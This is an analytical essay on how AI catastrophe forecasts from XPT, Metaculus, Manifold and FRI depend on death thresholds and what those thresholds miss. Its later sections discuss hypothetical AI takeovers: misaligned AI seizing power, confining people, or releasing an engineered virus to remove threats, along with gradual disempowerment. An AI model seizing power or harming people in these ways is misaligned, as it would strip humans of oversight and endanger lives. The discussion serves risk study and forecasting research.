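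Suppose Hugging Face and its customers had lost $1.5 billion. FRI's question would still resolve to "no", since it requires $100 billion or 50 deaths. OlegEterevsky gives an AI-led cyberattack that causes a significant outage or leak as a qualifying example, but adds that the attack "shouldn't be possible without the AI involvement". This attack would not have happened without AI, but skilled human hackers might have managed something similar, so traders could argue about whether he meant that the attack would not or could not have happened without AI. On Metaculus, the agents' behaviour was certainly unexpected, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own systems, so an administrator would have to decide whether it had monitored the agents properly. If the administrator decided it had not, the exclusion for negligence would turn the answer to "no".

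## How much do the forecasts change when the threshold changes?

The XPT gives the cleanest measure of what a threshold does to a forecast, because the same people answered both AI questions under the same attribution clause. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these are 2022 forecasts. The medians for AI by 2100 were:

| Group | 10% criterion | 5,000 criterion | Ratio |
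|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |

A disaster that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive will nearly always have killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so the first probability includes nearly all of the second. If each row were one person's beliefs, the superforecaster would expect 82% of AI catastrophes to leave at least 5,000 survivors, and the expert would expect 75% to. Both groups therefore put most of their catastrophe probability on disasters that kill somewhere between a tenth of humanity and almost everyone. The two medians don't show which part of that range forecasters had in mind.

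The ratio also depends on the deadline. For 2030, the superforecasters gave 0.01% for the 10% criterion and 0.0001% for the 5,000 criterion, a hundredfold difference. They may have thought that AI systems of the next few years could do terrible damage but had almost no chance of killing nearly everyone. But forecasters have little practice telling one in a million from one in a hundred thousand, so this ratio deserves less weight than the ones for 2100.

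Changing the threshold also changes which danger looks worst. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they rated AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A donor who used these forecasts to choose between the two would fund nuclear safety under the first threshold and AI safety under the second.

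### How a factor of five compares with other choices

Other choices change the XPT's forecasts about as much as the threshold does. The median forecast for extinction through AI was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the fifth of them who best predicted other people's forecasts. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median was 0.225%. When FRI asked the general public the extinction question, the median was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds and different example probabilities.

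The materials FRI gave forecasters may have narrowed the gap between their forecasts for the two thresholds. They included seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. If forecasters moved towards 5% on both questions, the experts' forecasts of 12% and 3% are closer together than they would otherwise have been.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. It asked both groups for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the worried and 1% among the sceptics. For an existential catastrophe caused by AI, which also includes some outcomes with survivors, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The worried group's median fell by a factor of 1.6 between the two questions, and the sceptics' by a factor of about 8. The questions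 differ in cause as well as severity, since the institute's summary of the 60% question doesn't name a cause.

The XPT forecasts follow the same pattern, but more weakly. The AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters, and their forecasts fell by less when the threshold rose. People who worry about a hostile AI, which could pursue survivors, have less reason to distinguish a death toll of 60% from one of 100% than people who think mainly of accidents and wars.

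### The Metaculus chain, worked through

On Metaculus, the probability of a near extinction caused by AI is the product of the forecasts on the three linked questions in the Ragnarök series. Each row below uses community forecasts.

| Date | 10% fall, any cause | AI is the cause | Fall reaches 95% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| October 2025, with August's last link | 33% | 27% | 22% | 2.0% |
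| Autumn 2025 | 33% | 27% | 30% | 2.7% |
| June 2026, with October's first link | 33% | 25% | 30% | 2.5% |

The 22% comes from a list of related questions beside Tamay's question in August 2025, and the 30% from Metaculus's own page for the question that autumn. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the last question in the chain was still 30%, from 329 forecasters, so the best current estimate for the whole chain is about 2.5%.

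Multiplying the first two links gives the chance of an AI catastrophe under the 10% criterion, which was 13.2% in early 2025 (0.33 × 0.40) and about 8% in June 2026. Raising the threshold from 10% to 95% therefore cut the forecast by half in early 2025 and by a factor of 3.3 in 2026. The XPT's ratios are larger, which makes sense because its criterion of 5,000 survivors is far stricter than the 400 million survivors implied by a 95% threshold.

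The last link is the least stable of the three. The Metaculus forecast was 57% on an older copy of the question, which had 230 forecasters, and then went to 50%, 22% and 30%. In early 2025 the middle half of the forecasts ran from 15% to 87.5%, so the community figure averaged people who thought an AI catastrophe would probably stop well short of near extinction with people who thought it almost certainly would not stop short.

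The cause makes a large difference here too. In September 2023, Metaculus combined the answers with a formula that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. For three of the causes, it produced these figures for the period up to 2100:

| Cause | 10% fall | Near extinction | Share that becomes near extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
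| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |

These forecasters considered AI about twice as likely a cause as nuclear war at the 10% threshold and more than fifty times as likely at the 95% threshold. The choice of threshold therefore matters far less for their forecasts about AI than for those about nuclear war.

The formula for combining individual forecasts also mattered. In one set of readings, the probability of a 95% fall in population from any cause was 12.16% with the ordinary community forecast and 3.66% with the weighted one. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026) reports a Metaculus mean of 5%, as of March 2026, for extinction or near extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that, close to the 2.5% from the chain.

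### Which gaps are contradictions?

In October 2025, lbiii's question, on AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people, stood at 2%, while jzima's question, on extinction from any cause, stood at 1%. One person could consistently hold both forecasts, but only if they thought it likely enough that a few thousand people would survive an AI catastrophe.

Let *q* be the chance that, after AI has reduced humanity below 5,000, nobody is left by 2100. Then

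P(extinction by 2100) ≥ 2% × *q*.

If the probability of extinction is 1%, *q* can be anything up to 50%. A consistent forecaster could therefore give both answers if she thought at least half of these tiny populations would last until 2100 and nothing else was likely to kill everyone. This is possible, but it is a strange view of a disaster on that scale. Rounding might explain part of the gap, because 1.4% and 1.5% would appear as 1% and 2%.

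The chain's 6.6% for early 2025 can be consistent with 1% for extinction, because a forecaster can think that most disasters that kill 95% of humanity would not go on to cause extinction. Critics have nonetheless cited gaps of this kind as evidence that Metaculus forecasts contradict each other.

To test the numbers properly, we need a forecast for what happens after a 95% loss, which the 400 million question provides. It stood at 30% in December 2024. Multiplying that by 6.6% gives 2.0%, twice the community's 1% for extinction, so the early 2025 figures were probably inconsistent. The calculation assumes that the 30% applies to AI as it does to any other cause, and that most AI disasters come early enough for the 20 years to end before 2100. Forecasters at the time expected them early, with a median date between 2035 and 2037.

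The newer figures pass the same test. A 2.5% chance of an AI-caused near extinction and a 22% chance of extinction afterwards give about 0.6%, which leaves room for other causes within the 1%. The newer figures fit less well with lbiii's 2% chance of a fall below 5,000, which would require about 80% of AI-caused near extinctions to continue to below 5,000. Yet only 22% of falls below 400 million are supposed to end in extinction within 20 years. One person could accept both forecasts only by believing that most populations of a few thousand would survive for decades, or that AI disasters would kill a much larger share of people than other disasters.

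The community forecast on will_aldred's (2024) question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* was 7% in early 2025 and 2% that October, from 142 forecasters. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by mid-2041. Combined with the 7% forecast, this implies at least a 5% chance of extinction before 2100 (0.75 × 7%), five times the figure on jzima's question. With the later 2%, the minimum is 1.5%, and rounding could account for the remaining difference. Lower forecasts of extinction after AGI have therefore removed most of this contradiction too.

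### Where the inconsistencies come from

The forecasts conflict mainly because a different group answers each question, from about 1,800 people on extinction to 44 on the 400 million question. Each forecast could be reasonable for the group that made it and still conflict with the others.

Small crowds and the choice of average also make it harder to compare forecasts across thresholds. When lbiii's question had 44 forecasters, its page showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. Half of the forecasters were at or below 1%, so the other half must have averaged at least 37%. The median barely reflects those higher forecasts. An older copy of Tamay's 10% question, with 347 forecasters, had a closer median and mean, at 30% and 36.1%.

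The threshold's apparent effect depends on whether medians or means are compared. The median forecast drops from 30% for the loss of a tenth of humanity from any cause to 1% for AI reducing the population below 5,000, a factor of 30. The mean drops from 36.1% to 19.1%, a factor of less than two. The median reflects what a typical forecaster thinks, while the mean is raised by a minority who are very worried.

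Forecasts near zero are also hard to interpret. A copy of jzima's question with 1,285 forecasters showed a community forecast of 1%, with the middle half of forecasts between 0.1% and 8%. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1%, so at least a quarter of the forecasts were at the minimum. Some of those forecasters may think extinction is far less likely than that, and others may have chosen the minimum because forecasting extinction can never earn them anything.

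### Medians do not multiply

Even if the same people answered every link of the chain, multiplying the community forecasts wouldn't give the community's view of the outcome, because a median of products is not the product of medians. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | AI is the cause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2% |
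| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The medians of the first two columns are 20% and 50%, and multiplying them gives 10%, but the median of the products is only 4%. If the three had answered 50%, 80% and 30% in the second column, the medians and their product would be the same, but the median of the products would be 16%. Multiplying the medians can therefore give a result that is too high or too low. The size of the error depends on whether the people who expect a catastrophe also expect AI to cause it, which community figures don't show.

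The range for the whole chain is wide, but multiplying the ends of the ranges for the three links exaggerates it, unless forecasters who give high or low probabilities on one question tend to do the same on the others. In early 2025, the lower quartiles were 14%, 15% and 15%, which multiply to 0.3%. The upper quartiles were 52%, 75% and 87.5%, which multiply to 34%. These products describe a forecaster who is at the lower quartile on every question, or at the upper quartile on every question.

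Dividing the XPT's medians, as the first table does, has the same flaw. The typical superforecaster's own ratio could differ from 5.6, although the distortion should be smaller when the same people answered both questions.

### More than one catastrophe in a century

The chain also somewhat understates the chance of an AI catastrophe because a century can contain more than one catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and, independently, a 25.6% chance of one from another cause. The chance of at least one is then 33%, as on Metaculus. The chance of both is 2.6%, and AI comes first in half of those cases. If she takes "it" in the title of the second question to mean the first catastrophe, she would answer 26%, and the two answers would multiply to 8.7%, although she believes 10%.

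This effect lowers the estimate by about an eighth, so it can't explain gaps of a factor of two or more between questions. Differences in who made the forecasts and how they were averaged explain those gaps much better.

Some inconsistencies come from individual forecasters. One participant in the XPT later recalled that some forecasters had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Such answers don't necessarily affect the median, but they suggest that some forecasters gave little thought to whether their forecasts were consistent.

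### Newer forecasts with a stated death threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered a version of the 10% question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. FRI described two worlds, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity were:

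| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By 2100, the forecast risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Moving from the 10% criterion to the 5,000 criterion in the XPT has about the same effect. A reader who doesn't know which scenario a forecast assumes can therefore be as far off as one who doesn't know the threshold.

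The rapid-progress forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 5% and 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without any assumption about progress. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but this panel isn't more pessimistic than those experts. The two groups are made up of different people, so we can't tell from this comparison whether anyone changed their mind.

Forecasts rise steeply when the threshold drops far below 10% of humanity. For 2050, the panel's forecast is 62% for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, compared with 1% to 5% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A tenth of humanity is about 17 million times as many people as 50, but the probability of the smaller event is only 12 to 62 times as high. Part of that difference is due to the damage clause, since an expensive accident that kills nobody would count.

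The MIT AI Risk Initiative's study of 24 AI risks, which drew on more than 270 experts, uses an intermediate threshold of a million deaths. It found that 18 of the risks were more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic in the next five years if no one acts to reduce them (University of Queensland, 2026). With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. A 10% chance in five years for a single risk is at least ten times the FRI panel's highest figure for a 10% catastrophe by 2030.

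The difference can't all come from the number of deaths, because the experts gave a single probability that covered mass deaths, financial losses or political collapse. A respondent who was sure that AI would never kill a million people could still have answered 20% because they expected financial losses.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a lower threshold in its study of biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if language models reached certain scores on performance tests. But 100,000 deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the 10% criterion, and the study covers one year and one type of disaster. To convert its forecasts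 into a probability of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100, someone would have to estimate how many such epidemics would grow thousands of times larger.

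## What do population thresholds miss, and what do they count by mistake?

Lowering a death threshold from a tenth of humanity to a million people, or to 100, makes more disasters count. But no death threshold counts a disaster that kills nobody, and several of the outcomes that worry AI researchers most might kill very few people. Bad outcomes that the criteria miss are false negatives. Population criteria also produce false positives, outcomes that meet the threshold but are acceptable, or at least not the kind of disaster the question is meant to measure.

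### Losing control without dying

The most direct false negative is an AI takeover that most people survive. Suppose governments and companies give AI systems control of factories, power grids and weapons, and the systems then stop taking orders. If the AI systems are far more capable than people, they can keep control without killing anyone, because nobody can threaten them. They might leave people a small share of the world's resources and use the rest for their own purposes.

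*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes humanity's permanent loss of control over its future as a likely outcome if current AI development soon leads to AI with human-level abilities. People could still live well if the AIs had even a slight regard for human welfare, because the AIs could easily share their technology and would have to give up only a little matter and computing power.

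Humans could also lose control without any AI seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Most income goes to people because they work, and most production serves them because they have money to spend.

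If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose out to those that don't. Wages shrink, households account for a smaller share of total spending, and companies have less reason to make what households want. States that come to rely on taxes from AI companies also depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues compare them to countries that live on oil revenue. Culture could drift too, as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch and replace friends and advisers.

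Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

The death count could stay low throughout this process because people might be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep or increase their wealth while their influence over the economy and government shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable, which they think could plausibly end in extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans are unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long, even if every AI does what its user wants. But if the deaths come after 2100, or too slowly to reach the threshold within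 a five-year window, the questions still resolve to "no".

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of these gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while economies still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The scenarios therefore depend on AI replacing nearly all human work, including governing.

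A dictatorship could use the same technology to make itself permanent. Today's rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or side with a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken this check by doing much of the security forces' work and predicting unrest early enough to stop it. A ruler with this technology would have little need for mass killing. Even a very violent regime could fall short of the 10% criterion, since the deadliest governments of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, far fewer than 830 million. If a regime did kill that many, a resolver using the Ragnarök clause might decide that the dictator, not AI, was the principal cause.

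The last of these false negatives is a future that is comfortable but far poorer than it could have been. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows quickly while almost all activity goes into computing for purposes that have nothing to do with people. Living standards might not fall, but humanity would lose the chance to use those resources for its own ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a similar future in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humans ended up in a "terrarium" while AI used everything else. They also imagine an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so makes people relive the same "best" day for ever. They consider this outcome implausible, but it would leave the population unchanged.

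### How much do the criteria leave out?

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a set of guesses that allow a rough estimate. In *I'm often asked*, he put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. His other figures divide this into four parts:

| Outcome | Chance | Do most people die? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die as a result | 11% | Yes |
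| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% | No |
| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | No |

The last row includes a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, and people "driving ourselves crazy". A question about whether most of humanity will die would cover 20 of the 46 percentage points and miss the other 26. The 10% criterion would miss somewhat fewer, because it would also count disasters that kill between a tenth and a half of humanity. These estimates are one person's guesses.

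His figures also imply that a takeover is as likely as not to leave most people alive. Other people who worry about AI disagree sharply on this, and how much the choice of threshold matters depends on who is right.

### Would a takeover kill most people?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumes the same in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If such an AI had effectively all power, it would expand its industry until it boiled the oceans or took the planet apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect. Soares and Greenblatt disagree about whether the AI would be that indifferent.

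Greenblatt argues that even a very weak motive could be enough for an AI to keep people alive, because doing so would take so few of its resources. The AI could expand its industry at full speed until it was able to build shelters, move everyone into them, and then continue expanding. He thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Distant galaxies would move out of reach during the delay as the universe expands, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use.

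The AI might keep people alive because its training left it caring slightly about them. It might also do so as part of a trade. It could expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for humanity's survival, or it could make a deal with beings it can never contact by predicting what they would do in return, an idea known as acausal trade.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a weak motive to save people, and about a 20% chance that a weak motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is too impatient to accept a delay or is racing against other AIs. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a weak motive is enough to save people from industrial expansion. He then allows for a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, which improves people's odds a little.

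He estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction, a 4% chance that extinction happens because the AI actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and a 5% chance that the AI kills everyone to take or keep power. Together, these make extinction about 25% likely given a takeover. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). In a later comment, he raised his estimate for a high death toll from industrial expansion from around 25% to perhaps 35%.

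Yudkowsky and Soares reject this view. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on the book's website, they say it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They compare the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison. Nobody would add to such a warning that a miracle might save the friend's life.

Their main argument is that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. An AI that wants "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction, or it might decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might first edit them to suit its other preferences, as people might edit parasites out of nature. Yudkowsky said on a podcast that getting an AI to care a tiny amount is as hard as getting it to care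 completely. He compared this to a computer that usually runs an old operating system and occasionally runs Windows 11. Programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11.

Greenblatt's critics also question whether a weak preference would ever affect what the AI does. A commenter on his notes gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. A reader on Redwood Research's blog put the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10–15% at most, but described one way such caring might work. If the AI lost 1 unit of value for each human death and gained 1,000 units for each star it could use, killing everyone would lose it 8 billion units, as much as 8 million stars are worth. The reader thought the AI would therefore accept a delay to avoid killing everyone.

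That depends on how much the AI would lose through the delay. Another comment on the notes gives an example in which preserving Earth loses the AI one galaxy of a hundred billion stars, about a billionth of what it could reach. At 1,000 units a star, the AI would give up 100 trillion units to save 8 billion, so it would kill everyone even though it cared about each person. An AI willing to devote a fixed share of its resources to people, such as a billionth, would spare them.

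Greenblatt replies that share-like caring is common, and that even people who mostly try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics answer that humans are only one example, and that AI systems form their preferences very differently.

The fight for control could also be deadly. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would be at risk from missile strikes, sabotage or a rival AI, and releasing an engineered virus would reduce all three risks. Greenblatt points out that coups among humans usually kill few people, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response while the AI was still building power. His critics reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and trading partners who won't impose sanctions, and an AI may need neither.

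Nobody has evidence of how an AI would behave after a takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His 85% is a guess, but near-certainty of extinction requires confidence in two strong claims about minds that don't exist yet: that almost no AI capable of a takeover would care about people in a share-like way, and that nobody else would compensate it for keeping them alive.

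### What the disagreement does to the thresholds

Suppose two forecasters both see a 20% chance of an AI takeover early enough for its consequences to unfold before 2100, and see no other danger from AI. One thinks a takeover would have a 95% chance of killing everyone. She should answer 19% on the 5,000 criterion and between 19% and 20% on the 10% criterion. Her answer would be about the same under almost any population threshold, and close to her probability of a takeover.

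The other accepts Greenblatt's figures, so he should answer about 5% on the 5,000 criterion. On the 10% criterion, his answer could be from about 10% to 20%, because an average death toll of 35% can arise in different ways. If every takeover short of extinction killed 35% of people, all of them would count. If about two-thirds of those takeovers killed almost nobody and the rest killed nearly everyone, the average would be about the same, but around half of all takeovers would miss the threshold.

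Greenblatt's definitions would lower his answers further. He defines extinction as everyone dying within 300 years of the takeover, so some of the extinctions he forecasts would happen after 2100. He also counts people as dead if they are altered without their consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying, but a resolver who counted living bodies would count them as survivors.

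His notes cover only part of what population criteria miss. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and excludes cases where they acquire it through trade and mostly keep their side of the deal. Kulveit and colleagues describe people handing over power because AI does the job better, and much of that falls outside his definition. A 50% expected death toll is therefore little evidence about gradual disempowerment.

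A takeover might also kill either very few people or nearly everyone, because people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to kill the rest. Forecasts for the 10% and 5,000 criteria would then be almost equal, but both would leave out the takeovers that kill very few people. Someone who expects everyone to die would also give nearly equal forecasts, so similar forecasts at different thresholds don't show that the forecasters have accounted for loss of control.

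### Who counts as human?

Questions can produce false positives for extinction partly because of how they define a human. The Manifold extinction market that expires in 2030 counts only biological humans. A person with ordinary genes grown in an artificial womb would count because they could have children with people from around the year 2000. A heavily altered person born to a human mother would count because they descended from humans through live births. Someone both heavily altered and grown in an artificial womb might not count, even if they thought of themselves as human and led a good life.

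The market would also count everyone's voluntary move into computers as extinction. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* would not. It concerns whether smarter-than-human AI will cause humanity to go extinct or suffer "a fate worse than extinction" before 2075, and it counts any non-biological successors that people "voluntarily turned into" as humanity. Under this rule, humanity would not have survived if an AI scanned everyone by force.

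The count then depends heavily on what "voluntarily" means. Suppose an AI that controls the economy offers people a choice between a modest life in their own bodies and a far richer one as software. Most might choose software, but a commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought this would be ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if people agree to it or would be fine with it on reflection. Another commenter suspected that many people, including religious people who hope for an afterlife, would rather die than live as an upload. Greenblatt and his commenters agreed that someone whose stored mind never runs again is effectively dead.

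Whether uploaded people count as human could matter well before everyone has uploaded. If about 1.2 billion people left their bodies within five years and births continued as the UN projects, the number of biological humans would fall by a tenth. Under a biological definition, Tamay's 10% question would resolve to "yes". The XPT's version might not, since it counts deaths and requires AI to cause them.

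How to count people who move to other planets is a smaller version of the same problem. Greaves points out that location has no moral importance in itself, so an empty Earth would be no catastrophe if people were flourishing elsewhere. The Manifold market would still count people who had moved, but "global population" in the XPT's question could be read as excluding them.

### Disasters that humanity recovers from

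Mass deaths from which humanity recovers can also meet population criteria. Suppose an AI-designed virus kills 1.5 billion people in 2040, about 17% of those then alive, and then disappears. If the population then grew at today's rate of 0.83% a year, it would regain its earlier level in a little over twenty years. Growth is likely to be slower by then, and the population might never return to that level, but civilisation could continue much as before.

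A question about global catastrophe reasonably counts 1.5 billion deaths, which would be the worst disaster in history. But the count is a false positive if someone uses the forecast to estimate existential risk. The 5,000 criterion can also count a temporary disaster, as McCaslin and colleagues' "at any time" wording does.

Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be very bad and would object to counting it as a catastrophe. According to Greaves, some of them care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, and others think the world would be better off without humans because they do so much harm to other animals. But she thinks that even people with these views are likely to regard a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship as a catastrophe. Population criteria would not count such a dictatorship.

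### In defence of counting people

The strongest argument for population criteria is that they are clear, since a headcount doesn't require anyone to decide which fates are worse than death. The Manifold question that covers a fate worse than extinction doesn't use a count. Instead, its creator plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100 about what probability would have been correct in 2023. One trader expected enormous hindsight bias, and pointed out that the poll can take place only if the catastrophe hasn't happened.

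Counting deaths also keeps forecasters from mixing their values into their predictions. People with very different moral views can agree that the death of a tenth of humanity would be terrible, but they disagree about disempowerment. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post that introduced the paper (Kulveit, 2025), asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence during the industrial revolution, which people don't generally regard as bad.

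Aristocrats lost power to other people, though, and they went on living under laws that human voters and officials made. If power passes to AI systems, people's safety will depend on how those systems treat them, and the change may be irreversible. The comparison is reassuring only if the AIs that take over the economy are likely to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues concede that one mild version, in which AIs produce most culture but still make it for people, is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

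Some people go further and would welcome AI successors. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that some top AI researchers and executives hold such views. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about other minds too, but don't expect the AIs humans are building to fulfil those broader values.

A forecaster who agrees with Barnett would therefore not regard every future in which humanity survives but is disempowered as a false negative. A question that counted all such futures would resolve to "yes" in some she considers good. A population criterion avoids this disagreement by leaving out both the benign cases and the terrible ones, such as the permanent dictatorship.

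### Eight scenarios against the three criteria

In every row of the table below, AI causes the event, the resolver accepts this, and the event's immediate effects occur before 2100. Only biological humans count toward the population. The last column gives a judgment on whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe, marked "disputed" where the answer depends on contested values.

| Scenario | 10% criterion | 95% criterion | 5,000 criterion | Existential catastrophe? |
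|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control by force, kills few people and keeps the rest confined for ever | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Yes |
| Institutions stop depending on people, who stay rich but lose all influence | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Disputed |
| An AI-backed dictatorship kills 50 million people and can never be removed | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Yes |
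| AI takes land and energy from people, whose numbers dwindle to zero over 300 years | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Yes |
| AI takes control and kills half of humanity within a year | Counted | Not counted | Not counted | Yes, if control is permanent |
| An AI-designed virus kills 1.5 billion people, and civilisation recovers | Counted | Not counted | Not counted | No |
| Everyone chooses to become digital within ten years and lives well | Counted, if uploading counts as a loss | Counted, if uploading counts as a loss | Counted | Disputed |
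| AI kills all but 3,000 people, who never recover | Counted | Counted | Counted | Yes |

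## How have forecasters tried to define disempowerment without deaths?

A population threshold can't capture a world in which AI rules and nearly everyone is still alive. Forecasters have instead tried criteria based on very long durations, limits on income and well-being, lists of warning signs, and questions about who is in charge. Some of these criteria still would not count that scenario.

### A collapse that lasts a million years

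The longest duration comes from the project in which FRI brought worried and sceptical participants together. It ran in April and May 2023, and FRI published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They recruited two groups of 11. One group consisted of specialists whom they expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. The other consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had all put the chance of extinction through AI below 1% in the XPT. For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

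Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts as unrecoverable if either annual world output is below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars or the population is below 1 million, and this begins before 2100 and remains so without a break for at least a million years.

A trillion dollars is about 1% of world output in 2022. By rough historical estimates, output was last that low in the eighteenth century. A million people is 200 times the XPT's threshold of 5,000, and a million years is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

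The long duration prevents false positives from temporary catastrophes. If an AI-designed virus kills a billion people and civilisation recovers within a century, the answer is no. The collapse clause also covers some extinctions that come too late for the XPT. If AI left 200,000 people alive in 2095 and the last of them died in 2300, the population would remain below 1 million from 2095 onwards, including after extinction.

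Under the output limit, fifty million people who each produced $15,000 a year would count as a collapsed civilisation if their numbers and incomes never grew, even though they would be richer than the average person today. Their combined output would be $750 billion.

A more serious problem is that the definition misses most takeovers with many survivors. If AI systems ran a huge economy and permanently confined 100 million people, the population would be far above 1 million, and output would be far above $1 trillion, assuming that statisticians still counted what the machines produced. The question would resolve no, even though the survivors had been disempowered.

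The median sceptic gave 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover". This person may have been just as worried as before, but their forecast fell because the question didn't cover that outcome.

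The gap between the groups also partly reflects how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose them. A commenter on FRI's EA Forum summary pointed out that failing to persuade people selected for their scepticism is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. Another replied that superforecasters in the XPT, who were not selected for scepticism, had barely changed their views either.

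### Why FRI left out dystopia

Ord's concept of existential catastrophe includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which people survive under a terrible order they can never escape. FRI's definition includes the first two but not dystopia.

Josh Rosenberg, the study's first author, explained the narrower definition in an EA Forum exchange collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. The team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but after a few interviews with experts it still lacked satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" was even harder to define. Some key people on the worried side agreed to the narrower definition.

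Rosenberg was replying to Ryan Greenblatt, who had objected to the project's emphasis on extinction. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would probably not kill everyone, so a forecast of extinction leaves out much of what worries him. Rosenberg pointed out that the main question also covered unrecoverable collapse. This only partly answers the objection, because the collapse clause would also miss most of the takeovers Greenblatt expects people to survive.

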